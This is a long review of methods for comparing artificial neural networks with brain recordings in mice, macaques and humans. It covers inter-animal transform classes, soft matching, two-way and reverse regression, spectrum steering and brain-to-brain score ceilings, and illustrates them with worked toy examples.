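Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, try to measure how much flexibility a mapping needs. They define the inter-animal transform class for a given brain area as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between individuals as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if the other contains all of its functions and more. For example, one-to-one matching is stricter than linear mapping because every such matching is also a linear map. Strictness decides only between sets that predict equally well.

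Researchers would then use this class of maps to compare networks with brains in both directions. Any two brains in the population can predict each other, so a network indistinguishable from a member of the population should predict the brain and be predictable from it.

Nobody can search through every possible set of functions, so Thobani and colleagues compare a handful of known methods. They look at how accurately each one predicts the same area in another individual, and at what they call specificity, which is how well it tells areas apart. They measure specificity with the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well data fall into groups. For one individual's responses in one area,

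s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average dissimilarity to the same area in other individuals and b is the average dissimilarity to other areas. The final score is the average over all individuals and areas. It is close to 1 when the same area looks much alike in everyone and different from all other areas, and 0 when a and b are equal. Some invented numbers show how a map can fail by being either too strict or too flexible.

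| Map | Same area (a) | Other areas (b) | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Intermediate | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Very flexible | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The strict map finds little similarity even where it exists, and the flexible one finds it everywhere.

The score also rises with accuracy alone. If a new map lowered both dissimilarities in the middle row by 0.2, the gap between them would still be 0.4, but the score would rise from 0.50 to 0.67. Some of the connection between prediction and specificity is therefore built into the measure.

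### Matching single units

The strict alternative in these comparisons is soft matching, which Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed to compare systems with different numbers of units. Each unit may divide its weight among several partners. If the two systems have N and M units, every unit in the first gives out a total weight of 1/N and every unit in the second receives 1/M. The score is the largest possible value of

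Σ P_ij r_ij,

where P_ij is the weight that connects unit i to unit j and r_ij is the correlation between their responses.

Suppose one network has an animal unit and an indoor unit whose responses are uncorrelated, and another has two identical animal units and one indoor unit. Soft matching assigns 1/3 of the total weight to the match between the first network's animal unit and one of its counterparts, and 1/6 to the match with the other. The indoor unit also has a weight of 1/3 on its counterpart, but its remaining 1/6 must go to an animal unit, with which it has zero correlation. The score is therefore 5/6, although linear regression would predict each network perfectly from the other. Soft matching thus detects a change in the share of units with a given preference, which Cao and Yamins worry a linear map can hide.

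Khosla and Williams also found evidence that individual units matter. They compared small image classifiers trained from different random starting weights, and gradually rotated the features of one so that each new feature mixed the original units. The match between the networks declined steadily, in both early and late layers. The same happened with networks that had different architectures or training images. If training fixed only the geometry and left the units arbitrary, rotation would have made no difference. A comparison that allows every linear map does not take this regularity into account.

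Khosla and Williams then compared four ImageNet classifiers with fMRI responses from four participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Linear regression scores could not distinguish the architectures or the three visual pathways they examined. Under soft matching, the two convolutional networks scored higher than the two transformers in the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition. All four networks were also more similar to this pathway than to the others. They note that this agrees with what researchers would expect of object classifiers. That is reassuring, but nobody knows the correct ranking of the four networks.

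### How activation functions disturb linear maps

Thobani and colleagues first tested the methods on a simulated population, in which each "individual" was a separate training run of the same network. The network was an AlexNet trained without labels, a leading model of mouse visual cortex. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear activation function. Here the function was softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), which is close to zero for very negative sums and nearly linear for large positive ones. The researchers also added noise like that of real neurons.

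Ridge regression predicted the outputs of the middle layers only moderately well from one run to another, but the sums before the activation function were close to linearly related in every layer. The activation function disturbed this relationship, and the next layer's sums restored it, which Thobani and colleagues call the "zippering" effect. The moderate predictions therefore need not mean that the runs had learned quite different features.

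For example, suppose two units in one run have sums u and v, and a unit in another run has the sum u − v. If u and v are 2 and 1 for one image and −2 and −3 for another, the second run's unit has a sum of 1 and an output of 1.31 for both images. The first run's units have outputs of 2.13 and 1.31 for the first image, and 0.13 and 0.05 for the second. Subtracting these outputs predicts 0.81 for the first image and 0.08 for the second, when both should be 1.31. Other weights could give the correct prediction for both images, but no weights work for all possible sums.

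The remedy has three steps:

1. Undo the activation function in the source network, using ln(eʸ − 1) for an output y.
2. Apply a fitted linear map to the recovered sums.
3. Apply the activation function again to predict the target's outputs.

The three-step transform predicted the same layer in other runs substantially better than ridge regression did. It is probably close to the best possible, because a seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns to do the same job was not much more accurate. The transform also had the highest specificity, ahead of ridge regression, soft matching and representational similarity analysis.

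The seven-layer network had lower specificity than the three-step transform because it found more similarity between different layers. It still had a slightly higher silhouette score than ridge regression because it predicted the same layer more accurately. The silhouette score can therefore favour a far more flexible map over a linear one.

The simulation is informative because the researchers knew the activation function and could record every unit. But they acknowledge that different random weights and a different order of training images may not produce the same kind of variation as different genes and experiences do in animals.

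### Results in mice and people

The mouse data came from 31 animals that viewed 118 visual stimuli while electrodes recorded neurons in six areas. The researchers averaged each response over 50 trials and predicted each mouse's responses from the pooled neurons of the others. They did not know the neurons' activation functions, so they used an approximate version of the three-step transform. This version first reshapes the distribution of each neuron's responses to be closer to a bell curve, and it uses an exponential function in the last step.

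This approximate transform predicted the same area best, followed by ridge regression and then soft matching. Soft matching also had the lowest specificity. The methods' predictions ranked in the same order in the simulation, which suggests that activation functions complicate comparisons between real brains too. The small number of stimuli limited the absolute scores, and the ranking could change with more data.

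For humans, Thobani and colleagues used fMRI responses to 1,000 images from the Natural Scenes Dataset in seven areas: V1, V2, V3, V4 and a higher area in each of three pathways. Ridge regression best predicted one person's responses from another's and best separated the areas. The dissimilarities it found between areas also followed the visual hierarchy more closely than those from soft matching. The three-step transform predicted nearly as well but had no advantage, perhaps because fMRI is too coarse to show the effect of individual neurons' activation functions. Sparse regressions, which use few voxels for each prediction, were worse at both predicting responses and separating areas.

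This is the best evidence so far that a linear map is a reasonable standard for fMRI, though only among the methods compared. A thousand images were too few to test a very flexible map. Part of the need for mixing may also come from the scanner. A voxel in one person pools a different set of neurons from any voxel in another, so this alone could make a linear map necessary even between two people with identical representations. Applying the result to similarity judgements, which involve no voxels, would therefore be risky.

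Thobani and colleagues also regard the full linear class as provisional. Given the evidence that individual units are reproducible, they expect the true class to allow linear mixing only within certain groups of units, which would make it stricter than ridge regression and looser than soft matching. Cao and Yamins also mention that rotations may be enough. A class limited to rotations would preserve all distances between images and could distinguish network A from network B.

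### Regression in both directions and topographic networks

Ordinary regression from a network to a brain can fail to reveal network features that the brain lacks. Suppose a network has an animal unit, an indoor unit and 100 units for textures that a brain area does not represent. The regression can predict the area's responses perfectly by giving the texture units a weight of zero. Predicting the network from the brain would reveal the difference, because the brain's responses could not predict the texture units.

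Thobani and colleagues used this standard to revisit a dispute about topographic networks. Margalit, Lee and colleagues, in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, place a network's units on a simulated sheet of cortex and add a training objective, weighted by α, for nearby units to respond similarly, as nearby neurons do. When α is 0, the network is not topographic. The version with α = 0.25 best reproduced the spatial layout of visual cortex. Its responses also scored as more brain-like than those of non-topographic networks under one-to-one matching, but linear regression from the networks to the brain did not distinguish them.

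With human fMRI data from higher ventral cortex, Thobani and colleagues again found little difference between the networks when they predicted the brain from them. When they predicted the networks from the brain, the differences were large, and the versions with α = 0.25 or 0.5 scored highest. Averaged over both directions, regression separated the networks much more than soft matching did. It also increased the separation between the four classifiers that Khosla and Williams had compared.

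This second method also supports topographic networks, so the case for them no longer rests on one-to-one matching, under which every network predicted the brain poorly. But a network can also be easy to predict because it has few distinct features. If every unit responded only to animals, a few voxels that respond to animals could predict the entire layer. Encouraging neighbouring units to respond alike may somewhat reduce the number of distinct features. Since the topographic networks stood out only when the brain predicted the network, a good control would be a non-topographic network with the same effective dimensionality.

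The advantage of two-way regression was also smaller in mice. When Thobani and colleagues compared four networks with the mouse recordings, stricter methods separated the networks more in one direction, while more flexible methods did so in the other. All methods did about equally well when averaged over both directions.

### Whether prediction and specificity conflict

Thobani and colleagues conclude that there is no inherent trade-off between predicting the brain well and identifying the right mechanism. They cite an early version of Avitan and Golan's work among the studies that suggested such a trade-off. But the two groups tested different kinds of identification. Thobani and colleagues' specificity measure mostly tests whether a map can distinguish between brain areas, or between layers of the same network. In their recovery simulations, Avitan and Golan tried to identify which of 20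 networks had produced a set of choices.

Brain areas are probably easier to tell apart with a linear map than networks are. Several nonlinear stages separate V1 from the higher ventral areas, and a linear map cannot reproduce them. The final layers of two good image classifiers are not separated in this way, and fitting them to human data makes their geometries even more similar. A linear map could therefore distinguish V1 from V4 in every person but fail to distinguish two networks that both resemble V4.

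When Thobani and colleagues compare candidate networks, they measure how far apart the scores are. They cannot check whether the right network scores highest, because nobody knows which network is right for a real brain. A wrong network can score highest, as CLIP ResNet-50 often did in the recovery simulations.

Their results do show that a stricter method is not always better at identification. Soft matching separated areas poorly because it found too little similarity between individuals. Avitan and Golan's simulations could not reveal this problem, because the candidate models included the network that generated the data, with its features unchanged. If each simulated participant came from a separate training run, an unfitted comparison might lose some of its advantage. The loss may be small, though, because linear CKA almost always matched layers correctly across training runs in Kornblith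 and colleagues' test.

The recovery problem also stands, but Avitan and Golan demonstrated it only for odd-one-out choices. Both studies would be compatible with a mild trade-off for neural data.

A simulation could combine the two approaches. Several training runs of one architecture would stand in for individual brains, and the researcher would estimate the transform class from maps between them. The researcher would then test whether a new run of the same architecture predicts the noisy responses of these individuals better than other architectures do, with maps fitted in both directions. Han and colleagues ran a similar test, but they used ridge regression in one direction and no noise.

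Similarity judgements would need their own transform class. Two people's judgements probably differ in far fewer ways than a matrix with a million entries allows, so a class based on real differences between people could be much stricter than the usual fit. The THINGS dataset has too few choices per participant to estimate this class. Participants made about 380 choices on average, far fewer than the recovery simulations needed to identify a network.

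### If people differ more than the sample shows

The Natural Scenes Dataset has only eight participants. If the wider population varies more than these eight do, a transform class estimated from them is too strict and could exclude a network for a difference that also exists between people. Suppose the strength of the animal feature relative to the indoor feature never differs by more than a factor of two among the people measured. Network A needs a map that changes this ratio by a factor of four, so it fails. If a larger sample includes two people who differ by a factor of four, the map is allowed and A passes.

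A itself has not changed, but passing is now weaker evidence that it is human-like. Passing shows that A could be some person's representation, but not that it is typical. The more people vary, the more networks pass. If matching two people sometimes took the full range of linear maps, A and B would both count as human-like, and this standard would give no reason to prefer either. Recording how common each kind of map is between people, and penalising the rare ones more heavily, would improve the standard. It would also fit Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte's view that the penalty is part of the hypothesis.

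Too little data from each individual causes the opposite error by making brains look less alike than they are. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that this can make their test too easy to pass. In mouse visual cortex, the measured similarity between animals rises with the number of recorded neurons, and extrapolation suggests it would approach 1.0. Much of the apparent difference between mice may therefore be due to sparse recordings.

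Sparse recordings limit how well other animals' neurons can predict a neuron, but they don't limit a network's predictions in the same way. A recorded animal provides only the noisy responses of the neurons the electrodes reached, while a network provides thousands of noiseless units. If other animals predict a neuron with a correlation of 0.50 and a network predicts it with 0.45, the network reaches 90% of the reference. If recording more neurons raised the reference to 0.80 and left the network's score unchanged, the network would reach 56% of the reference.

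Feather and colleagues suggest that some networks may also exceed the reference because they represent something like an average brain, without any individual's peculiarities, and so predict each person better than another person can. To distinguish this from the effect of sparse data, researchers can plot the similarity between individuals against the number of neurons, images and repetitions. If the curve has levelled off, the remaining differences between individuals are probably real. If it is still rising, better recordings would raise the reference that the network has matched.

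## Predicting the network from the brain

A regression from a network to a brain can leave out network features that the brain lacks, so Thobani and colleagues also predicted networks from human fMRI responses. The difference between the results in the two directions depends on how many of the network's features the brain shares and how strong those features are.

Suppose a network has ten features that vary independently across images, and a brain area carries only two of them. With enough noiseless data, the forward regression, from network to brain, predicts the area perfectly, while the reverse regression, from brain to network, predicts the two shared features perfectly and the other eight not at all. The table compares this network with a second that has only the two shared features and a third whose shared features have four times the variance of the others.

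| Network | Forward | Reverse, average over features | Reverse, share of total variance | Correlation of image distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shared features only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Ten equally strong features | 100% | 20% | 20% | 0.45 |
| Ten features, the shared two stronger | 100% | 20% | 50% | 0.89 |

(The last column compares squared distances between images in the network and the brain, and assumes that all the features have distributions of the same shape.)

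All three networks have the same forward score, although their geometries differ greatly. In the second network, features that the brain lacks make up 80% of the average squared distance between images. A reverse score can also mislead. The third network's geometry is close to the brain's, but its reverse score, averaged over features, is only 20% because weak features count as much as strong ones.

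Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) examine the same asymmetry in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, using known properties of a scene instead of brain responses. They start from an older mathematical result that, given enough random features, a linear map can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. In their simulation, small networks received a scrambled version of two coordinates. Once a network with random weights had about 100 units, a linear map could recover both coordinates almost perfectly, as it could from a trained network.

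The reverse regression distinguished three networks that all had nearly perfect forward scores. With 1,024 units, the two coordinates explained about 20% of the variance in the random network's features, 78% in a trained network's, and 99% when training also penalised large weights.

### Driving a network with brain activity

Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, used a more demanding test. They fitted a linear map from a brain area's responses to activations in one layer of VGG-16. For new images, they replaced the layer's activations with those predicted from the brain and ran the remaining layers. If the area and the layer play the same role, the network should still recognise the object without receiving the image.

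Two of Sexton and Love's datasets were human fMRI recordings, one with 1,916 images from 958 categories and the other with 1,200 images from 150 categories. For both, they measured how well the network ranked the correct category above the others. The third dataset contained recordings from V4 and IT in two macaques that saw 3,200 images. These images did not fit the network's categories, so they compared the network's output with the output it gave for the actual image.

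Sexton and Love found that every brain area drove the network best through a late layer, even V1 in the human data and V4 in the macaque data. This differs from the usual match between early layers and early visual areas, of which *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* reviews several examples. But when they analysed the macaque recordings in the usual way, predicting the neurons from the network, they did find that match.

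The two results are compatible because ordinary regression scores predictions of the whole response, while the network's decision depends only on the part that helps classify the object. Most of the response in an early area may reflect simple visual properties, which early layers predict well, while a small part carries information about the object's category.

Sexton and Love suggest that the category information reaches early areas through feedback from IT, and the timing of the macaque responses supports this. Activity in V4 at first helped to predict later activity in IT, but for category information the influence ran first from IT to V4. Category information was measured by how well each area's activity could drive the network.

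Late layers may do best simply because they are easier to drive. An early layer holds a lot of visual detail, and a recording may be too poor to restore it. Sexton and Love argue that such a recording gives no grounds for claiming a match with an early layer. They also drove the network with the image pixels, reduced to 1,200 components, and this worked best through the earliest layers. When they added random noise to a layer, later layers removed much of it.

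These checks show that the method does not always favour late layers, but they do not rule out an effect of poor data. The pixel components had no measurement noise, while the fMRI data came from a single viewing of each image. Random noise also differs from the errors of a fitted map. If a recording lacks some visual detail, that detail will be missing from the predictions for every unit, and later layers cannot restore it.

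Driving a network successfully is also weaker evidence of a shared representation than it seems. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) used model stitching, a related technique that feeds one model's features into another through a fitted map. They found that even clustered random noise could drive a network trained on ImageNet. A plausible reason is that the map only has to send each cluster to a place the network associates with the right category. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes such failures to standard stitching ignoring invariances, the changes to an input that leave a model's features the same.

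The V1 result therefore shows that the recordings contain some category information, but it does not show that V1 is a late stage of processing. It also means that "this layer corresponds to V4" is an incomplete claim, because one layer may best predict most of V4's response while another may be the best place to use V4's information about objects. A list of best-matching layers cannot by itself show that the brain and the network process images in the same order.

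Reversing the regression does not necessarily remove the usual correspondence. In *Brain hierarchy score*, Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021) predicted human brain activity and network units from each other and measured how closely the order of the layers followed the order of the visual areas. Across 29 networks, better image classifiers tended to score lower. Sexton and Love's test differs in that it scores the network's decision.

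### Common and unique units

In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) used the reverse regression to find which individual network units have a counterpart in the brain. The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026, compares networks with neurons in macaque IT. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), it used 1,320 natural or realistic synthetic pictures of ten kinds of objects, including bears, cars and faces, and another 300 that show the same objects as drawings, outlines or other artistic variations.

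Networks that explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Predictions between monkeys were about equally good in both directions, so Muzellec and Kar conclude that the asymmetry reflects a real mismatch between networks and brains. They call the units that IT predicts well "common" and those it predicts poorly "unique".

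Common units are also more closely related to behaviour. *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, a conference abstract by Muzellec and Kar (2025), describes recordings from 288 sites in two macaques that had to tell the ten objects apart, two at a time. Eighty people provided human data. The 10% of units that IT predicted best were more accurate than the 10% it predicted worst at predicting how well both people and macaques distinguished the objects. The accuracy of IT's predictions varied similarly across units in four quite different architectures, including AlexNet and a vision transformer.

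Similarly, monkey neurons that could be predicted well from other monkeys' neurons were better at predicting human behaviour. A unit with a low reverse score is not necessarily unlike neurons in the brain, since some of a monkey's own neurons are also harder to predict from another monkey's.

The split into common and unique units contains information missing from the average reverse score. In the example with ten equally strong features, a rotation could spread the two shared features evenly over all ten units. IT would then predict 20% of the variance in every unit, so the average would still be 20%, but the network would have no distinct common units.

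Muzellec and Kar report that reverse prediction depends on the dimensionality of the features, the training objective and adversarial robustness. According to the summary of a later talk, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, increasing a network's capacity or optimising it for a single task improved forward prediction but worsened reverse prediction. A larger network would be expected to show this pattern if it kept the features it shares with the brain and added many others.

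Kutluozen and colleagues found a similar trade-off without brain data. They compared three sizes of DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, on artificial scenes in which they knew the position of every person and animal. A linear map from the smallest model's features predicted 85.5% of the variance in the positions, and this rose to 91.4% for the largest model. But the share of the features' variance that the positions explained fell from 25.7% to 16.9%.

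Training networks on a different objective may improve prediction in both directions. In *Distinct contributions of memorability and object recognition*, Ziaee, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict which images people are likely to remember. These networks explained variance in IT that recognition networks missed, and fewer of their units lacked a counterpart in IT. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from training networks only to name objects, while IT serves several purposes.

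*Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* (Fide, Muzellec and colleagues, 2026) compared 38 networks with IT responses recorded while two monkeys either just viewed images or actively discriminated between objects. The networks predicted IT slightly less well during the active task, but predicting the networks from IT showed no significant overall difference (p = 0.577). In both directions, the active task reduced scores more for responses 170 to 200 milliseconds after an image appeared than for those at 70 to 100 milliseconds. Later responses are more likely to reflect feedback, which most of these networks lack.

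### Steering the spectrum

A network might become easier to predict if it concentrated more of its variance in fewer directions. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this by training a ResNet-50 with SimCLR on 100 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They added a training term that controlled the spectrum of one late layer. If the eigenvalues fall roughly as

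λ_i ∝ i^(−β),

a larger β means that the strongest directions hold more of the variance. The extra term penalised the difference between β and a chosen target. Brain data played no part in the training.

Kostousov and colleagues then compared the layer with recordings from up to 168 sites in macaque IT, made while the monkeys viewed 3,200 images. They combined the forward score F and the reverse score R into a two-way score,

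2FR / (F + R).

The two-way score is the harmonic mean of the prediction scores in the two directions, so it stays low if either score is low. In the networks with the largest β, reverse prediction rose from 12% to 29% of the variance, and the two-way score rose from about 20% to 31%, a relative improvement of 55%.

Forward prediction probably fell by at least a quarter, although they describe the loss as modest. Their rounded figures include a reverse score of 29% and a two-way score of 31%, which imply a forward score of about 33%. The same calculation for the original network gives roughly 45% to 60%. The loss depended more on the strength of the extra training term than on β.

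Part of the gain in reverse prediction could have come without the features becoming more like the brain's. Kutluozen and colleagues prove that r predictors can explain at most

(λ_1 + … + λ_r) / (sum of all λ_i)

of a network's variance, which is the share in its r strongest directions. Suppose the power law held for all 3,199 directions that 3,200 images can span after subtracting the mean. The 168 strongest directions would then hold 17% of the variance at β = 0.4 and 93% at β = 1.4. No recording from 168 sites could explain more than that with a linear map. (Kostousov and colleagues estimated β from only 11 components, so the real limits could be quite different.)

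Low-dimensional features can also raise the reverse score of a poor network. In two of Kutluozen and colleagues' tests on computer-generated images, an untrained network had a higher reverse score than a trained one, although its features predicted image properties less well. The untrained network's features varied along only a few directions. Dividing each reverse score by its upper limit makes such comparisons fairer. For DINOv3 on one set of artificial scenes, the trained network reached 35% of its limit and an untrained copy reached 5%.

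The same correction would help interpret the steering result. The network's effective dimensionality fell as β rose, and reverse prediction kept improving beyond β = 1, the value earlier work reported for visual cortex. Matching the brain's spectrum therefore cannot explain the whole gain.

The change still seems to be more than an artefact. If the network had concentrated its variance in directions unrelated to IT, the reverse score should not have risen, however high its upper limit. A larger share of the network's variance now lies in directions predictable from IT, as in the third row of the table of toy networks. But the drop in forward prediction suggests the network also lost some of the information IT carries, or kept it in a form harder to extract. The experiment used one architecture, one layer and one set of recordings, so other networks may respond differently.

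### What a low reverse score can mean

A linear map from the recorded neurons cannot predict some of the components that networks rely on. York University quotes Muzellec as saying that these are components "that the brain does not appear to use". That claim is broader than the measurements support, because the brain may still carry the same information in neurons that the electrodes missed, or in a nonlinear form.

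If a brain area carried all ten features of the toy network but the electrodes picked up only two, the reverse score would again be 20%. The symmetry between monkeys does not rule this out, because two recordings of similar size can predict each other equally well even if both miss most of IT. To separate sparse sampling from a real mismatch, a researcher can take a few hundred units from a second training run of the same architecture, add realistic noise and use them to predict every unit of the first. If this reverse score is also low, sampling could explain much of the asymmetry, whereas a high score would make the low score for IT better evidence of a mismatch.

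Noise also affects the two directions differently. The ceilings that Maier and colleagues analyse apply when a model is used to predict noisy brain responses. In the reverse direction, the noisy responses are the predictors and the network units have no noise. If 70% of the variance in a site's averaged response is signal, and that signal matches a network unit exactly, the site can still predict 70% of the variance in the unit. Noise of this size therefore cannot by itself lower the score for a perfect match to 12%.

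It can hide finer distinctions, though. Suppose a unit responds to the difference between two signals that correlate at 0.9, and two equally noisy sites each carry one of the signals. The difference has only a fifth of the variance of either signal, while the noise from both sites adds up. The sites predict only 19% of the unit's variance, although together they contain everything it represents. More sites with the same signals would improve the prediction, so noise lowers it more when few sites are sampled.

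Unique features, even if they are real, are compatible with the claim that a network contains the information in IT, but they weaken the claim that it organises images as IT does, because they contribute to the distances between images. Their weak relation to behaviour makes them less human-like, but it also suggests that they matter little for telling ten objects apart. They may have other uses, such as distinguishing ImageNet's many breeds of dog.

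Some of a network's internal features may be incidental even to its own task, because very different features can produce nearly the same outputs. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), Huang, Ostrow and colleagues changed the weights of trained networks in directions that barely affected their outputs. These changes could make an image classifier's features differ more from the original features than those of separately trained networks with other architectures did.

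But such differences can matter in unusual conditions. Huang and colleagues also altered small networks trained to remember three binary values. The altered networks still performed the task accurately, but one recovered less well when the researchers disturbed its activity, and another gradually lost the stored values during long delays. Features unique to a vision network could likewise seem to have no effect on its decisions about ordinary photographs, yet affect its decisions about unfamiliar ones.

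Applying the macaque results to people requires a further argument. Muzellec and Kar report that common units generalise across species, and these units predict human choices better than unique units do. This supports the view that the features shared with macaque IT also matter in human vision, but it is weaker evidence about the unique units. People may have features that macaques lack, such as those for recognising written words, so a unit that looks unique in a comparison with macaques could still have a human counterpart. Human fMRI can test this only coarsely, because a voxel may not reveal a feature that only a few of its neurons carry.

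## Which parts of the brain's response a prediction recovers

Predicting a network from the brain shows which of the network's features the brain lacks. The usual score for the reverse prediction does not show which parts of the brain's response the network can predict, because it averages over voxels and each voxel can mix several signals.

Suppose the responses of 100 voxels in an area depend on two independent and equally strong signals, one for animals and one for indoor scenes. Half of the voxels respond to the sum of the signals, and the other half to the animal signal minus the indoor signal. A network that carries only the animal signal predicts every voxel with a correlation of 0.71, and so does a network that carries only the indoor signal, with negative weights for the second half of the voxels. The two networks predict equally well although they share no signal.

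The animal and indoor signals produce different patterns across voxels. The response rises in every voxel when the animal signal rises, but when the indoor signal rises, it rises in half the voxels and falls in the other half. Each pattern is a direction in the space of possible responses, called a response dimension, and each network recovers only one of the two.

### Dimensions that recur across viewings

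Measured responses also vary along many dimensions that are only noise. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, use repeated viewings to find the ones that are not. They analysed V1, V2, V3 and V4 in the Natural Scenes Dataset, using the 515 images that every participant had seen at least three times. For each area, the method works as follows:

1. Divide each image's repeated responses at random into two groups, and average each group.
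2. Predict one set of averages from the other, using a regression whose predictions can vary along only a few dimensions.
3. Repeat this for 20 random divisions, in both directions, and find the dimensions that keep recurring. Each dimension u_j has a weight ω_j, which is larger the more consistently it recurs.
4. Predict the same responses from another person's brain or from a network, and measure how far these predictions can vary along each recurring dimension.

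Noise that differs between the two groups cannot help to predict one from the other, so it mostly drops out. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the predicted responses, the coverage of dimension j is

c_j = ‖Qᵀu_j‖².

It is 1 if the dimension lies entirely within the space of predictions and 0 if it lies entirely outside. The coverage of the first k dimensions is the weighted average

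C_k = (ω_1c_1 + … + ω_kc_k) / (ω_1 + … + ω_k).

In the example with 100 voxels, suppose noise makes the indoor dimension recur half as consistently as the animal dimension, so the weights are 1 and 0.5. The network with the animal signal then has a coverage of 1/1.5, or 0.67, and the network with the indoor signal has a coverage of 0.5/1.5, or 0.33.

Predictions from another person's brain had an average coverage of 0.959 for the first dimension and 0.868 for the first ten, so people share the most reproducible dimensions most fully. A single brain-to-brain score, such as the one in the NeuroAI Turing Test, would not show where agreement weakens.

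Nakamura and colleagues then compared ImageNet-trained and randomly weighted versions of four architectures. In 29 cases, the two versions of an architecture predicted the same brain area in the same person with correlations within 0.01 of each other. To judge the differences in coverage between these versions, the researchers used pairs of human brains that also had near-equal accuracy. Ninety percent of these pairs differed by less than 0.035 in average coverage. The trained and random networks differed by more than this in 23 of the 29 cases, and in 21 of them the trained network had the higher coverage.

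These ties were exceptions among 448 such comparisons, however, and the trained networks generally predicted the responses better too, with mean correlations of about 0.29 compared with 0.17 to 0.26 for the random ones. Telling a trained network from a random one is also easier than choosing between two good networks. A ResNet-50 trained on labels and one trained without them had almost the same accuracy (0.296 and 0.295) and similar coverage (0.776 and 0.765). A ResNet-18 with an accuracy of 0.295 had a coverage of 0.727, so the method does separate some trained networks with nearly equal accuracy.

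Part of the advantage of trained networks comes from how many dimensions their predictions use. When Nakamura and colleagues let the regression determine this number, the trained networks reached 83% of the coverage of a typical human brain and the random ones 59%. Fixing the number at two raised these figures to 96% and 80% and narrowed the gap by about a third.

High coverage of a dimension also does not guarantee an accurate prediction along it, because the predicted responses may vary in the right direction but for the wrong images. Nakamura and colleagues found that, on new images, coverage correlated with accuracy along the same dimension at 0.83 for brains, 0.73 for trained networks and 0.63 for random ones, so coverage is least informative for random networks. They did not try to interpret the individual dimensions, and they validated the method only in early and intermediate visual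 areas. Whether it works in the higher areas that respond to objects and faces is an open question.

### Networks that predict a brain as well as another brain does

In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) covered more of the visual system by comparing 47 networks with 19 regions in the early, ventral and dorsal visual cortex. The dorsal regions process motion and spatial layout, among other things. The researchers used fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second video clips. For each region, they selected a network's best layer on 1,000 clips and scored that layer on another 102.

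They scored every network with ridge regression and with representational similarity analysis, which involves no fitting. They then divided each score by the average score from matching one person's brain responses to another's. The table gives the best network's result in nine of the regions.

| Region | Ridge regression | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (early) | 110% | 57% |
| V2 (early) | 97% | 64% |
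| V3 (early) | 100% | 68% |
| V4 (ventral) | 92% | 53% |
| V3A (dorsal) | 126% | 85% |
| V6 (dorsal) | 121% | 86% |
| V7 (dorsal) | 88% | 61% |
| IPS1 (dorsal) | 104% | 59% |
| MST (motion) | 88% | 51% |

With regression, the best network reached or passed the brain-to-brain score in 13 of the 19 regions and reached at least 79% of it in the other six. With RSA, no network reached the brain-to-brain score in any region. The leading networks also differed greatly in design. V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting hidden parts of videos, did best in the early regions and most of the dorsal ones. A CLIP ResNet-50, which is trained only on still images and captions, had the best regression scores in several higher regions, including one that contains face-selective cortex.

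A network can pass the brain-to-brain score and still explain little of the brain's response. In V1, the best network explained only 17% of the variance in the measured responses. The brain-to-brain score is low because, as in the mouse studies, it is based on predictions from another individual's noisy recordings, while the network has no noise. Höfling and colleagues also predicted each person's responses from the average of the other nine, which removes much of the noise. This gave a substantially higher score, which they suggest may be a more meaningful target.

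The noise also gives the network an advantage over another person's brain in RSA, which makes the RSA results harder to dismiss. The network still does worse, so the geometry of these networks differs from the human one by more than people differ from each other. One would expect this if the features contain much of the right information in the wrong proportions, as in the toy network A.

Many networks were also effectively tied. Höfling and colleagues resampled the ten participants to obtain a 95% confidence interval for the best network's mean score, and counted any network whose mean fell inside it as equivalent. Several networks qualified in most regions, which agrees with the earlier ties on still images. But this rule counts networks as tied too easily, because some people have clearer recordings than others, which raises or lowers every network's score together and widens the interval.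 A network that scored slightly below the best one in all ten people could still count as tied. A test of the differences within each person would probably separate some of these networks.

### Reproducing a region's relations to other regions

Each brain region resembles some regions more than others, and Höfling and colleagues used this to separate the tied networks. They compared one person's V1 with all 19 regions of another person and called the resulting list of 19 scores V1's alignment pattern. They then computed the same kind of list for a network layer and correlated the two lists.

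Suppose one person's V1 predicts another person's V1 with a score of 1.0, V4 with a score of 0.7 and a face region with a score of 0.3. A layer that scores 0.8, 0.56 and 0.24 on the same regions has the same pattern, so its correlation with the human scores is 1. A layer that scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 predicts V1 equally well, but its correlation with the human scores is −0.57. It has features that predict V1 and others that predict the face region even better.

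The patterns are quite consistent between people. With RSA, the average correlation between one person's pattern and the rest of the group's ranged from 0.68 in V4 to 0.91 in V1. Höfling and colleagues also compared the patterns with the density of nerve-fibre connections between the regions, estimated from 1,065 other people. The patterns matched the connection densities better than chance in only six regions, including V1, V2 and V3, so the anatomical evidence supports them mainly in early vision.

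No network matched the human consistency. V-JEPA 2 did poorly on the pattern in most regions, despite its high ordinary scores for individual regions. With regression, it predicted V1 about as well as much higher regions, although a good V1 model's features should be too simple to predict higher regions linearly. In most regions, requiring a network to be near the top on both the ordinary score and the pattern left far fewer candidates.

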